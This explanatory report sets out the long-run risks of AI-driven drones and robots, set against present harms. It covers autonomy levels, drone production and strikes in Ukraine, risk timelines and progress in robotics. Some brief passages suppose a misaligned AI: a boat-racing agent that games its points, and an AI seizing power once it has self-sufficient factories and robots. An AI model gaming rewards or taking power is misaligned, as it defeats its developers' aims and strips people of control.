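# Long-run risks from AI-driven robots and drones, and how they differ from near-term harms

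## What is the worry about future robots and drones, and how is the argument built?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps to steer cars, warehouse machines and weapons. Some researchers expect it to lead to robots and drones that can do most physical work, including fighting, at low cost and in enormous numbers. They fear that these machines could make mass killing easier, make wars more likely or larger, or let a small group of people, or an AI system, seize power. Other researchers doubt that the machines will come soon, that they would be this dangerous, or that the question deserves much attention while existing weapons are killing people.

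Armies already use drones on a large scale. According to a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Ukraine produced around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, and Russia launched more than 50,000 Shahed attack drones against Ukraine that year. Walking robots are far behind. Duncan reported in *Killer robots are on the horizon* (2026) that Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, released footage in May 2026 of its humanoid robot cautiously loading a mortar.

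### The terms

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whatever its shape. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* similarly defines a robot as a powered physical system that controls its own sensing and action. Robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars both qualify. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually a flying one, controlled by a person, software or both. A hobbyist's camera quadcopter is a familiar example. ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* says current military drones are still primitive by a roboticist's standards.

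An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. It need not be sophisticated. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on such weapons, published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* in 2020. One commenter said that the treaty against landmines technically already bans a class of autonomous weapon. The institute thought the treaty against biological weapons was a better comparison.

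Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the thinking work that people do, at a competitive cost. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, suggests a practical test of whether you could hand the system a task, as you would to a skilled contractor, and expect a competent job. The cost condition matters because an AI engineer that cost ten times as much as a human one would change little in a factory or an army.

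A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, gives the example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game and circled round collecting points instead of completing the race. This happened because the points were a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted, not because anyone had built in malice.

In this report, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least one million people across several world regions within a few years. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, easily meets this definition, while a terrible war inside one country might not. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harm that affects roughly a tenth of humanity, so two authors may use the word for very different events. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction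 or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent dictatorship would count, even if everyone survived it.

### Degrees of autonomy

Between a drone with a pilot and a weapon that nobody supervises there are several stages:

- Remote control: a person steers the machine and decides when to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that drones still worked largely this way.
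- Human approval of each strike: software finds targets or proposes attacks, and a person must agree before anything happens. Grey and Segerie describe a system that the software company Palantir demonstrated in 2023, which recommended particular missile deployments and artillery strikes.
- A human able to intervene: the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can work like this. When too many missiles approach at once, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets and hits them, as ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* explains.
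- No human involvement after activation: the weapon searches, chooses and attacks. The Center for AI Safety gives a Kargu 2 drone in Libya in 2020 as the first reported use.

Real weapons can belong to more than one of these stages. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead can launch a missile that flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. In a sense, a person chose the target, but nobody supervises the missile after launch, and in ChinaTalk's example the radar could be on the roof of a school. Armed forces have already accepted this much autonomy.

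Human approval can also be a weak check. Grey and Segerie cite research on operators who have only seconds to check a target suggested by a computer and who tend, under that pressure, to trust the machine. A weapon that relies on such approval may in practice behave like one with no person involved in the decision. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article on the US Defense Department, sensibly concludes that how, and how far, people keep control of the whole system matters more than a person's place in relation to a decision.

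### The argument, step by step

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, reasons in four steps from machines that replace human labour to existential risk, and adds a fifth claim, that work on these problems is tractable but neglected. Applied to robots and drones, and with the military steps that other writers supply, the argument runs as follows:

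1. AI will come to do most human thinking work (a technical claim).
2. AI of that kind can control physical machines (technical).
3. Industry can then make those machines cheaply and in vast numbers (economic).
4. States, armed groups or AI systems will have reason to use them for force (political, except that an AI system's motives are a technical matter).
5. Defences and political restraints may not keep up (partly technical, mostly political).
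6. So preparation should start early (a practical conclusion).

Some of the danger would remain even if some steps in the argument were wrong.

80,000 Hours thinks it "surprisingly plausible (though far from guaranteed)" that AGI will arrive within a decade. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds no expert consensus on the date. If AGI never comes, factories will go on needing people, and no AI system will be able to run an army by itself. But a small drone that hunts people needs navigation and target recognition, which fall well short of general intelligence. The Future of Life Institute based its case about mass killing on near-future technology.

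Binder argues that an AI capable of "all remote work" would have the skills to run machinery, including a robot body, because that work includes mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. People have also handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so machines could do skilled physical work long before software could direct them. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*, reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the company that makes the Roomba, calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking". If Brooks's doubts extend to dexterous robots in general, AI would have to act on the world mainly through people, computer networks and simpler machines, such as drones, which don't need hands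 to fly into a target.

For the economic step, Binder supposes a robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out power, repairs and computing, and it assumes that the robot gets as much done in an hour as a worker does, which is in doubt. Binder then argues that robots building robots could set off an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth in physical production without human labour. Vasco Grilo, introducing Moorhouse's podcast with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. If machines stay expensive, or if making them still takes many workers, today's budgets and labour forces will limit the size of robot armies. That limit would still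 allow millions of simple drones, as Ukraine's 4 million show, but not forces in the billions.

For states, motives are the easiest part of the argument to believe. RUSI's commentary points to shrinking populations in China, Russia and Germany, and to drones costing a few thousand dollars that forced defenders in the Iran war to use interceptors costing millions. Grey and Segerie add that speed and the need to keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio link both favour removing the human operator. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs a Ukrainian drone maker, said in *The Wall Street Journal*'s *AI Warfare Is at the Point of No Return* (2026) that robots might kill Ukrainians in 50 years, but the Russians would do it within one. An AI system, by contrast, would have reason to use force only if it were misaligned or if somebody had given it violent aims, so anyone confident of solving misalignment can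 drop AI systems, but not states, from the list of likely aggressors.

Commenters on the Future of Life Institute's essay thought defences could cope, at least against terrorists with small drones, which have little range and cannot get through walls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers the harder case of a state with very advanced AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that drones can fight drones, but expects this to work only for a defender whose AI is comparably powerful. If defences do keep pace, or treaties hold, robot forces may end up balancing one another as other weapons have. The argument's premise is only that this may not happen. That premise is hard to refute, but it supports a case for precaution rather than a forecast of disaster.

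One reason to start early is cost. Vermeer and colleagues note that the robotics industry is young, so changing designs and standards is still relatively cheap, whereas engineers often had to retrofit network connections to older industrial systems not designed for them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people cannot always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve. But Vermeer and colleagues admit that few, if any, broad restrictions on what robots can do would be free of economic cost. Early rules might also be written for the wrong machines. Waiting would look better if clear warning signs appeared several years before the danger.

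### Three different dangers

Writers on the subject often run together three outcomes that have different causes and depend on different parts of the argument.

People could use robots and drones to kill on a large scale. The Future of Life Institute counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if a single person can directly cause many deaths with it, without an army in support. It argues that small armed drones like those in its 2017 film *Slaughterbots* would qualify. Vermeer and colleagues worry that attackers could hijack robots, cars and delivery drones that people bought for ordinary purposes. An individual might use them to stalk or assault someone, an organised group might run a terror campaign, and a hostile state or a misaligned AGI might strike ports, fuel stores and roads together. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (2026) goes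 further and treats any country with enough robots to run its economy as having a standing robot force. This seems too quick, because equipment is a large part of what makes an army, and the same piece grants that a warehouse robot would need "the right equipment" for military use.

Autonomous machines could also make wars start or spread, even if they don't do most of the killing. The Center for AI Safety argues that leaders who risk no soldiers face less political backlash, and that automated forces reacting to each other could produce a "flash war", much as trading software contributed to the 2010 stock-market crash, which unfolded within minutes. AI researchers warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons in a 2015 open letter. The Future of Life Institute later described a problem in designing such weapons. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour,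 so engineers have reason to make them less predictable. The institute's greatest fear is that a conflict of this sort would grow into a nuclear war. One of its commenters answered that governments fight over national interests, and that a clash is less likely to escalate if it destroys machines rather than killing people. Neither argument depends on AGI or billions of robots, since autonomous weapons in the hands of nuclear-armed rivals would be enough to test them.

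The remaining danger is the seizure of power. Amodei imagines a swarm of coordinated drones large enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. Dictators are now limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since people sometimes refuse. Amodei's main fear is that too few people with "fingers on the button" would remain. Binder reaches a similar conclusion through economics, arguing that a government that needs its citizens neither as taxpayers nor as soldiers can safely ignore them.

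An AI system might take power for itself, but it would then have to keep its power stations and chip factories running. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra calls a system that could do this "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI with the mines, factories and robots to maintain and expand itself without human labour. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez that physical embodiment and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AGI existed, but he expected that bottleneck to disappear quickly. An AI takeover is the easiest of these dangers to doubt because it requires almost every step of the argument to hold. If it were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe even with comparatively few deaths.

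### Decades or years

A long-run risk here is possible harm that depends on machine capabilities or numbers that do not yet exist. Many proponents now expect the key advances in AI much sooner than the decades the phrase used to suggest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei writing in January 2026 that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, but only if progress continued at its past pace, which was "not certain". Seven months later, Binder thought that nobody knew whether AGI would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

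Scharre, by contrast, still thinks we are decades away from what he calls a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for human minds to follow. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Amodei was predicting when an advance in AI would come, while Scharre was predicting when armies would change how they fight, which also depends on factories, budgets and generals.

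## What harm do autonomous drones and robots do today, and how do the long-run risks differ?

In late 2026, software flies many military drones for part of their journey and steers some of them into a target, but people still make most decisions about what to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Russia and Ukraine use machine vision on a large scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Both countries are also testing drones that select targets without an operator, and one of these tests appears to have killed three civilians.

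### What the machines do without a person

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually have a pilot, who controls them by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable. Other drones fly to coordinates entered before launch. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reports that pilots have become prime targets. This gives both armies a reason to use fewer pilots. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes growing use of drones with AI and explains why jamming may work less well against them.

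One Ukrainian interceptor drone automates nearly everything but leaves the main decision, the choice of target, to a person. In a combat test in the Kharkiv region in June 2026, an operator picked out an incoming Shahed drone on a screen and clicked once, and the interceptor then flew towards it, recognised it and homed in. InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, as saying the technology automates 95% of the process. That percentage is a poor measure of autonomy, because the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. Few people would object to automating that choice too, provided the software could reliably tell a Shahed from an aircraft with people on board.

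The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian convoys, can apparently pilot itself once it is over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). Self-piloting is a different ability from choosing targets, but news reports often use "AI drone" for both.

In the Middle East, much of the concern is about software that proposes targets. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says AI plays a growing part in generating targets. As an example, he says American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran. The article adds that analysts have also noted autonomous weapons in the American attacks, though such weapons are not yet widely used anywhere.

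In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces fly foreign-made drones. A drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher in September 2025 killed more than 70 people. Nobody has shown that a machine chose the target, and a drone can kill this many people without autonomy.

Armed ground robots are mostly remote-controlled guns on wheels or tracks. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot-mounted machine-gun turret that a soldier controls with a tablet, sometimes from a dugout hundreds of metres away. Ukrainian units began using such turrets in 2024. The robots can fight at night, shoot at low-flying drones and change position without exposing a gunner.

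Fedorov, whom President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed in July 2026, wants much more than this. In September he launched the Army of Robots, an initiative to replace people on the battlefield (Farrell, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, 2026). Its goals are to have a humanoid robot in combat within six months and to capture a Russian position without infantry within a year (YAC News, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots*, 2026). Fedorov has a record of building up drone forces quickly, but he is also promoting a new venture. A video he posted on the day of the launch showed hypothetical military robots in AI-generated footage.

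### How many drones there are

Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine made 10 million drones a year and was aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). RUSI's figure for 2025 was about 4 million. If both figures are right, output has more than doubled, but Zelensky is asking allies for money and so has a reason to quote the highest number he can defend.

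Procurement data show the same trend. In October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that its purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reports these figures in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline overstates them. An increase to 3.7 times the earlier level is a rise of 270%, and deliveries to one agency are not the same as national production, since charities also buy drones for the army. The ministry plans to double deliveries in 2027, when drones would account for more than half of the armed forces' weapons needs (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Україна планує подвоїти випуск дронів у 2027 році*, 2026).

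Very few of these drones can reach far into Russia. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts production of long-range drones at an average of 300 a day, or about 110,000 a year. That is roughly 1% of Zelensky's total, so nearly all the rest must be for use closer to the front.

Good figures for other countries are harder to find. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russia would make nearly 1.4 million drones that year, but that figure is too old to compare with Ukraine's for 2026. China makes most of the world's civilian drones, and both armies in Ukraine depend on Chinese parts, but China's military drone output is not public. American military drone production trails Ukraine's by millions a year, according to *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen, 2026).

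It is also unclear what share of these drones carry AI guidance. Meduza describes the use of automatic lock-on as large-scale, but drones that select targets remain experimental. Price may be part of the reason. The small Nvidia computers that investigators found in Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each, about as much as a simple attack drone, so adding one could double the price. Cheaper chips can handle simpler jobs, such as keeping a lock on a target. People arguing about the danger of robot armies sometimes wrongly treat a figure of 10 million drones a year as 10 million autonomous weapons.

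### Did a machine choose the target?

The best-known early case comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described attacks in 2020 on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons involved, and wrote that these systems could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets reported this as the first time a machine had decided to kill someone.

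There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but only weak evidence that it selected a human target. The panel described what the weapon could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 chose its own targets during the attacks or killed anybody. The manufacturer later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator gave the command. It has reasons to say so, but nobody has published evidence that would contradict it, such as data from a recovered drone.

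Investigators had much more evidence in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Ukrainian officers and the experts who examined the wreckage, people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where its software picked an exact target, most likely a propane tank, but the drone failed to get round a building on the way.

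Part of their evidence is that the Russian drones had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian officials said the data on its computer were not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that showed what kinds of object it had learned to attack.

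The lack of an antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The camera and computer might serve only for navigation. The code is the main evidence that software selected the target, but only Ukrainian officials and experts have described it, and their country has an interest in the story. Reporters from the *Times* saw two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. Meduza points out that the *Times* article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Later accounts rely on the same investigation, so they add little evidence.

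Even so, the technical details are consistent, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It seems almost certain that Russia was testing such drones, and probable that one killed these three people.

However, people chose the city, the petrol station and the type of object, and the software selected only among the objects of that type it could see. The drone meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but it decided far less than a machine that roams a city choosing whom to kill would.

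A Ukrainian test may have come closer to that. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that, about two years earlier, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten small drones towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. If the account is accurate, machines were selecting human targets well before the Zaporizhzhia strike, and with far fewer limits. But the account depends on the drone manufacturer's word, and the journal adds "if true".

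### The harm so far

Drones flown by human pilots have done most of the killing. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites data from one medical facility near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, where drone attacks on roads caused 70% of injuries among soldiers and civilians. The facility is unnamed and was behind a part of the front where Russian forces used drones to hunt vehicles every day, so the percentage can't be applied to the whole war.

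These deaths show how much harm cheap drones can do while people still control them. Any claim about autonomous weapons also needs these deaths as a baseline, because the question is whether such weapons would kill more civilians than the piloted drones, shells and bombs they replace.

Opponents of autonomous weapons, among them rights groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross, say that software may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, and that nobody can fully predict what a system will do after it has derived its own rules from thousands of images. Supporters answer that a weapon with a camera can at least check what it is about to hit, which an artillery shell can't do. Kramer reports that some experts would even require AI in future weapons for this reason. Settling the disagreement would require error rates from combat for both kinds of weapon, which armies have little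 reason to publish.

The strike in Zaporizhzhia does not help much here, although people often cite it. The drone seems to have recognised roughly what its makers wanted it to, but it failed at flying. The intended target was a petrol station in a city, so a drone that worked perfectly might have killed more people.

The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian property, so a commander who sends a drone to blow up an ordinary petrol station can't blame the software. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a commander lawfully ordered an attack on military trucks and the drone hit an ambulance. The commander, the programmers, the people who chose the training images and the officials who approved the weapon could all blame somebody else. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and says that it can't track each one through resellers. The cybersecurity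 strategist Matthew Rosenquist argues in *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (Help Net Security, 2026) that existing law lacks specific, shared standards for weapons that select their own targets. He wants international rules to include the authority to investigate incidents.

Blame is also hard to assign when a person formally approves each attack. In the Gulf News article, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks how anyone can ensure that operators use their own judgement rather than merely provide a "rubber stamp". A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so this average doesn't establish how long anyone spent on a given target, but it shows why she is worried.

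Civilian robots have done harm on a much smaller scale. In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. American investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Critics expect the same combination of software error and human inattention with weapons.

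Hackers who target robots have so far caused trouble rather than injuries. In 2024 they took over robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through the speakers. In 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could have let one hijacked robot infect others nearby. The flaw is a small, real example of the mass hijacking that Vermeer and colleagues worry about, but a vacuum cleaner or a lightweight walking robot can do only limited damage.

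### Six points of comparison

The long-run risks are mass killing, larger or more frequent wars, and the seizure of power by a few people or an AI system. They differ from the harms above in most ways that matter for policy, though sometimes by less than people assume.

| | Present harms | Long-run risks |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence exists | Wreckage, casualty records, accident investigations | Trends, historical comparisons, economic models, expert judgement |
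| What new technology is needed | None, or small improvements | Reliable autonomy in very large numbers; for some risks, AGI and factories that run without people |
| How many victims are possible | A few to dozens in a typical attack, thousands over a war | Thousands to millions; in the worst cases, everyone |
| Whether the harm is reversible | Not for the victims, but armies can change or withdraw a weapon | Sometimes; a permanent dictatorship or extinction would not be |
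| Who causes the harm | Armies, armed groups, careless companies, hackers | The same, and possibly small groups with large robot forces, or misaligned AI |
| Who can prevent it | Commanders, defence ministries, weapons makers, courts | AI developers, makers of chips and robots, governments acting together |

Near-term harms and long-run risks differ most in the evidence for them. Investigators can take apart a drone that fell on Zaporizhzhia, but they can't examine a robot army because none exists. People who study the long-run risks are often unsure of their own estimates. In a 2019 survey of researchers about ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the median respondent rated their confidence at only two on a scale that went up to seven. But evidence about the present can also be poor, as the Libyan case shows, and there is some useful evidence about the future. Growth in drone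 production and the falling price of onboard computers bear on both near-term harms and long-run risks.

Some long-run risks depend on more new technology than others. A "flash war" would need little beyond what Russia and Ukraine are already testing, whereas a lasting AI takeover would need far more. Amodei said in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This is only limited reassurance, because the Zaporizhzhia drone did not need one of those systems. It ran software on a computer that students can buy, and whoever launched it was evidently willing to accept failures.

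Not all long-run risks are irreversible. A war that killed several million people would be a global catastrophe by the definition used here, yet humanity has recovered from worse. Meanwhile, some present developments are hard to undo, because enemies who have learned how to build a drone will still know how after an army withdraws it.

The same actors are often involved in both near-term harms and long-run risks. A defence ministry that buys autonomous drones today may command a robot army later, and the rules it adopts now could shape how it uses that army. Preventing harm also gets harder as the number of actors grows. A commander can cancel a strike alone, but limiting robot forces would require rival governments to trust or inspect one another. Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty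 that covers such weapons, but Rickli called the agenda "very narrow" because it left out most military uses of AI, including generating targets.

The comparison reflects a disagreement about AI in general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes two outlooks that roughly match the two columns. In the first, AI is a fairly normal technology, and the danger comes from brittle systems, people who trust them too much, and the spread of new abilities to more groups. In the second, AI becomes increasingly autonomous or superhuman, and the danger is that power becomes concentrated or that people lose control. The drones in Ukraine are consistent with both outlooks, so people who hold the first will see them as the main concern, while people who hold the second will see them as an early sign of later dangers.

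### Near, severe and uncertain

How soon a harm could happen, how bad it would be and how sure anyone can be about it are separate matters, so these risks don't all fit on a single scale from small, certain, present harms to huge, speculative, distant ones.

More distant harms aren't necessarily more severe or more uncertain. A nuclear war would be extremely severe, and it could start this year with existing weapons. Care robots that bruise their elderly owners would be a minor problem, yet they may be further off than many of the military dangers, since they need dexterous machines that can work safely in a home. Astronomers can estimate fairly well how often large asteroids hit the Earth, although the next impact may be many thousands of years away, but it is hard to say how often an autonomous drone picks the wrong target today. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay about how AI could make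 mass destruction cheaper, argues that some narrow abilities available in the near term could be as dangerous as others that would need superintelligent AI.

Experts also disagree about whether autonomous drones are a near-term or a long-term risk. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) sorts eight weapons technologies that AI could make more dangerous into three time ranges. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with how new technology could cause suffering on a vast scale. The paper lists biological weapons and cyberattacks as "near-term" (within about five years). It lists autonomous drones as "intermediate" (more than five years away), along with automated strategic command and faster weapons research. Advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit are "long-term" (perhaps 10 to 30 years away).

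Drones rank behind cyberattacks mainly because they have to be physically built. According to *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a shorter companion to the report, software-based threats face fewer practical barriers than drones, which are constrained by hardware. Martin also expected high costs, regulation, slow military purchasing and technical problems in robotics to hold drones back.

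Current drone production and testing seem to conflict with this sorting. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, and at least two countries are testing ones that choose targets. In a detailed 2024 assessment, Martin noted that simple autonomous weapons already existed, that several countries were producing them, and that ordinary commercial drones could serve many purposes with new software.

Martin's report dates existential risks, and it puts drones in the middle group because Martin doubted that armies would soon have weapons that were both truly autonomous and mass-produced. In late 2026, most mass-produced drones have pilots or fixed coordinates, and most of those that select targets are experimental. Martin judged it possible but unlikely that autonomous weapons would prove more destructive than a nuclear war, because this would take enormous numbers of them. Claims that swarms could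 kill whole populations also depend on weapons being both autonomous and mass-produced.

So a drone can simultaneously be a present harm, a near-term cause of escalation and an intermediate risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which argued in 2020 that near-future technology would be enough for mass killing, would presumably date the catastrophe earlier than Martin did. They disagree more about how soon autonomy and mass production will be combined, and whether defences will keep up, than about what drones can do now.

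Martin acknowledged that the report's scores for whole scenarios, such as a war between great powers, came from "initial intuition and judgement", and that its ordering of weapons assumed robotics would advance slowly in the near term. If robots improved faster than expected, Martin wrote, autonomous weapons would rank higher, and biological weapons and cyberattacks would stand out less.

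## Would more capable AI lead to capable robots?

Martin's ordering assumed that robotics would advance slowly, so it matters whether progress in AI carries over to physical machines. By late 2026, it had carried over unevenly. Software drove taxis, flew delivery drones and picked goods in warehouses, but the best robot hands still failed at household jobs that most people find easy. More capable AI will probably make capable robots much easier to build, though drones are likely to benefit years before general-purpose robots do.

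### From an instruction to a movement

For most of their history, industrial robots repeated movements that engineers had programmed. An arm on a car assembly line might weld the same joint thousands of times, but it couldn't adjust if the joint moved.

Many newer robots divide the work between two AI models (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots*, 2026). An "embodied reasoning" model interprets the scene and makes a plan. A vision-language-action (VLA) model then turns camera images and a natural-language instruction into movements.

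Suppose someone asks a robot to sort rubbish into the right bins. In the design Google DeepMind (2025) described, the planning model can look up the local recycling rules online, decide where each object goes, and pass one step at a time in plain language to the action model, which moves the arm. For an arm with a simple gripper, each command may be only seven numbers, which set how the hand moves and turns and whether the gripper closes. The robot makes the movement, takes new pictures and computes the next command. Meanwhile, the planning model checks progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* gives the example of judging from video when to stop pouring coffee.

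Speed is one reason to use two models. A legged robot needs about 83 corrections a second to stay upright. A large language model can produce only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, according to *Claude plays robotics*, a set of experiments published by Anthropic (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). A smaller, faster network therefore has to handle balance and grip.

That network learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next movement from what the robot currently senses. Much of the training comes from human demonstrations. An operator steers the robot with a headset, or by moving a second copy of it, and repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The network learns to imitate the recordings. A virtual robot can also practise by trial and error in simulation, where it can fall over without damage and receives a numerical reward when it succeeds.

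Robot developers used to train a separate network for each task, but now they usually train one on a broad mixture of data before adapting it. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) said that one of its models could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Language models went through a similar change in the last decade, which is some reason to expect robots to improve in the same way.

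### Have robots only lacked a good controller?

Binder argues that robot bodies have been good enough for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think. Machines could do far more when people controlled them, and operators have used them to build structures underwater, perform surgery and handle radioactive material. Remote operation was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, because each machine still needed an operator.

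Binder's other example is the split-hook prosthesis, which has two rigid fingers on a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with it, so Binder infers that a capable mind can make up for a crude hand. Robot hands are already better than the hook. Workplaces can also change to require less dexterity. Factories require it because people designed them for workers with hands, but a robot doesn't need fingers to hold a drill if an engineer bolts the drill to its arm.

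These examples are good evidence about hardware but weaker evidence about AI, because each controller is a person who has spent a lifetime learning to move. Hook users also feel some of their grip force through the cable and shoulder harness, and early manipulators passed force back to the operator through mechanical linkages. Surgery is a better example for Binder, because for years surgeons worked by sight through robots that gave them almost no sense of touch.

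Part of the conclusion also follows from Binder's definition of AGI. If AGI can do every job that a person can do remotely, and operating a robot by remote control is such a job, then AGI can operate robots. But a system that wrote excellent software and couldn't guide a remote arm would not yet count as AGI, and the definition leaves open how long the world might have AI like that. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers match adults at draughts than match one-year-olds at seeing and moving about, and the pattern has lasted. Binder notes that AI now produces original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, while robots have only recently learned to fold laundry.

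Binder expects the gap to close because the methods that worked for language and vision are also proving useful for manipulation. That seems right about the direction of progress, but it is much less clear how far those methods can go with the robot data now available.

### The sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), iRobot cofounder Rodney Brooks argues that today's humanoid projects are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from enormous datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into slices of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using techniques that came out of work on telephone networks. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.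 Tesla and Figure, two makers of humanoid robots, planned to rely on video of people doing tasks, but video doesn't record touch.

Brooks uses two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much dexterity depends on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Nobody has built a robot hand that senses touch as well as Brooks thinks such tasks require.

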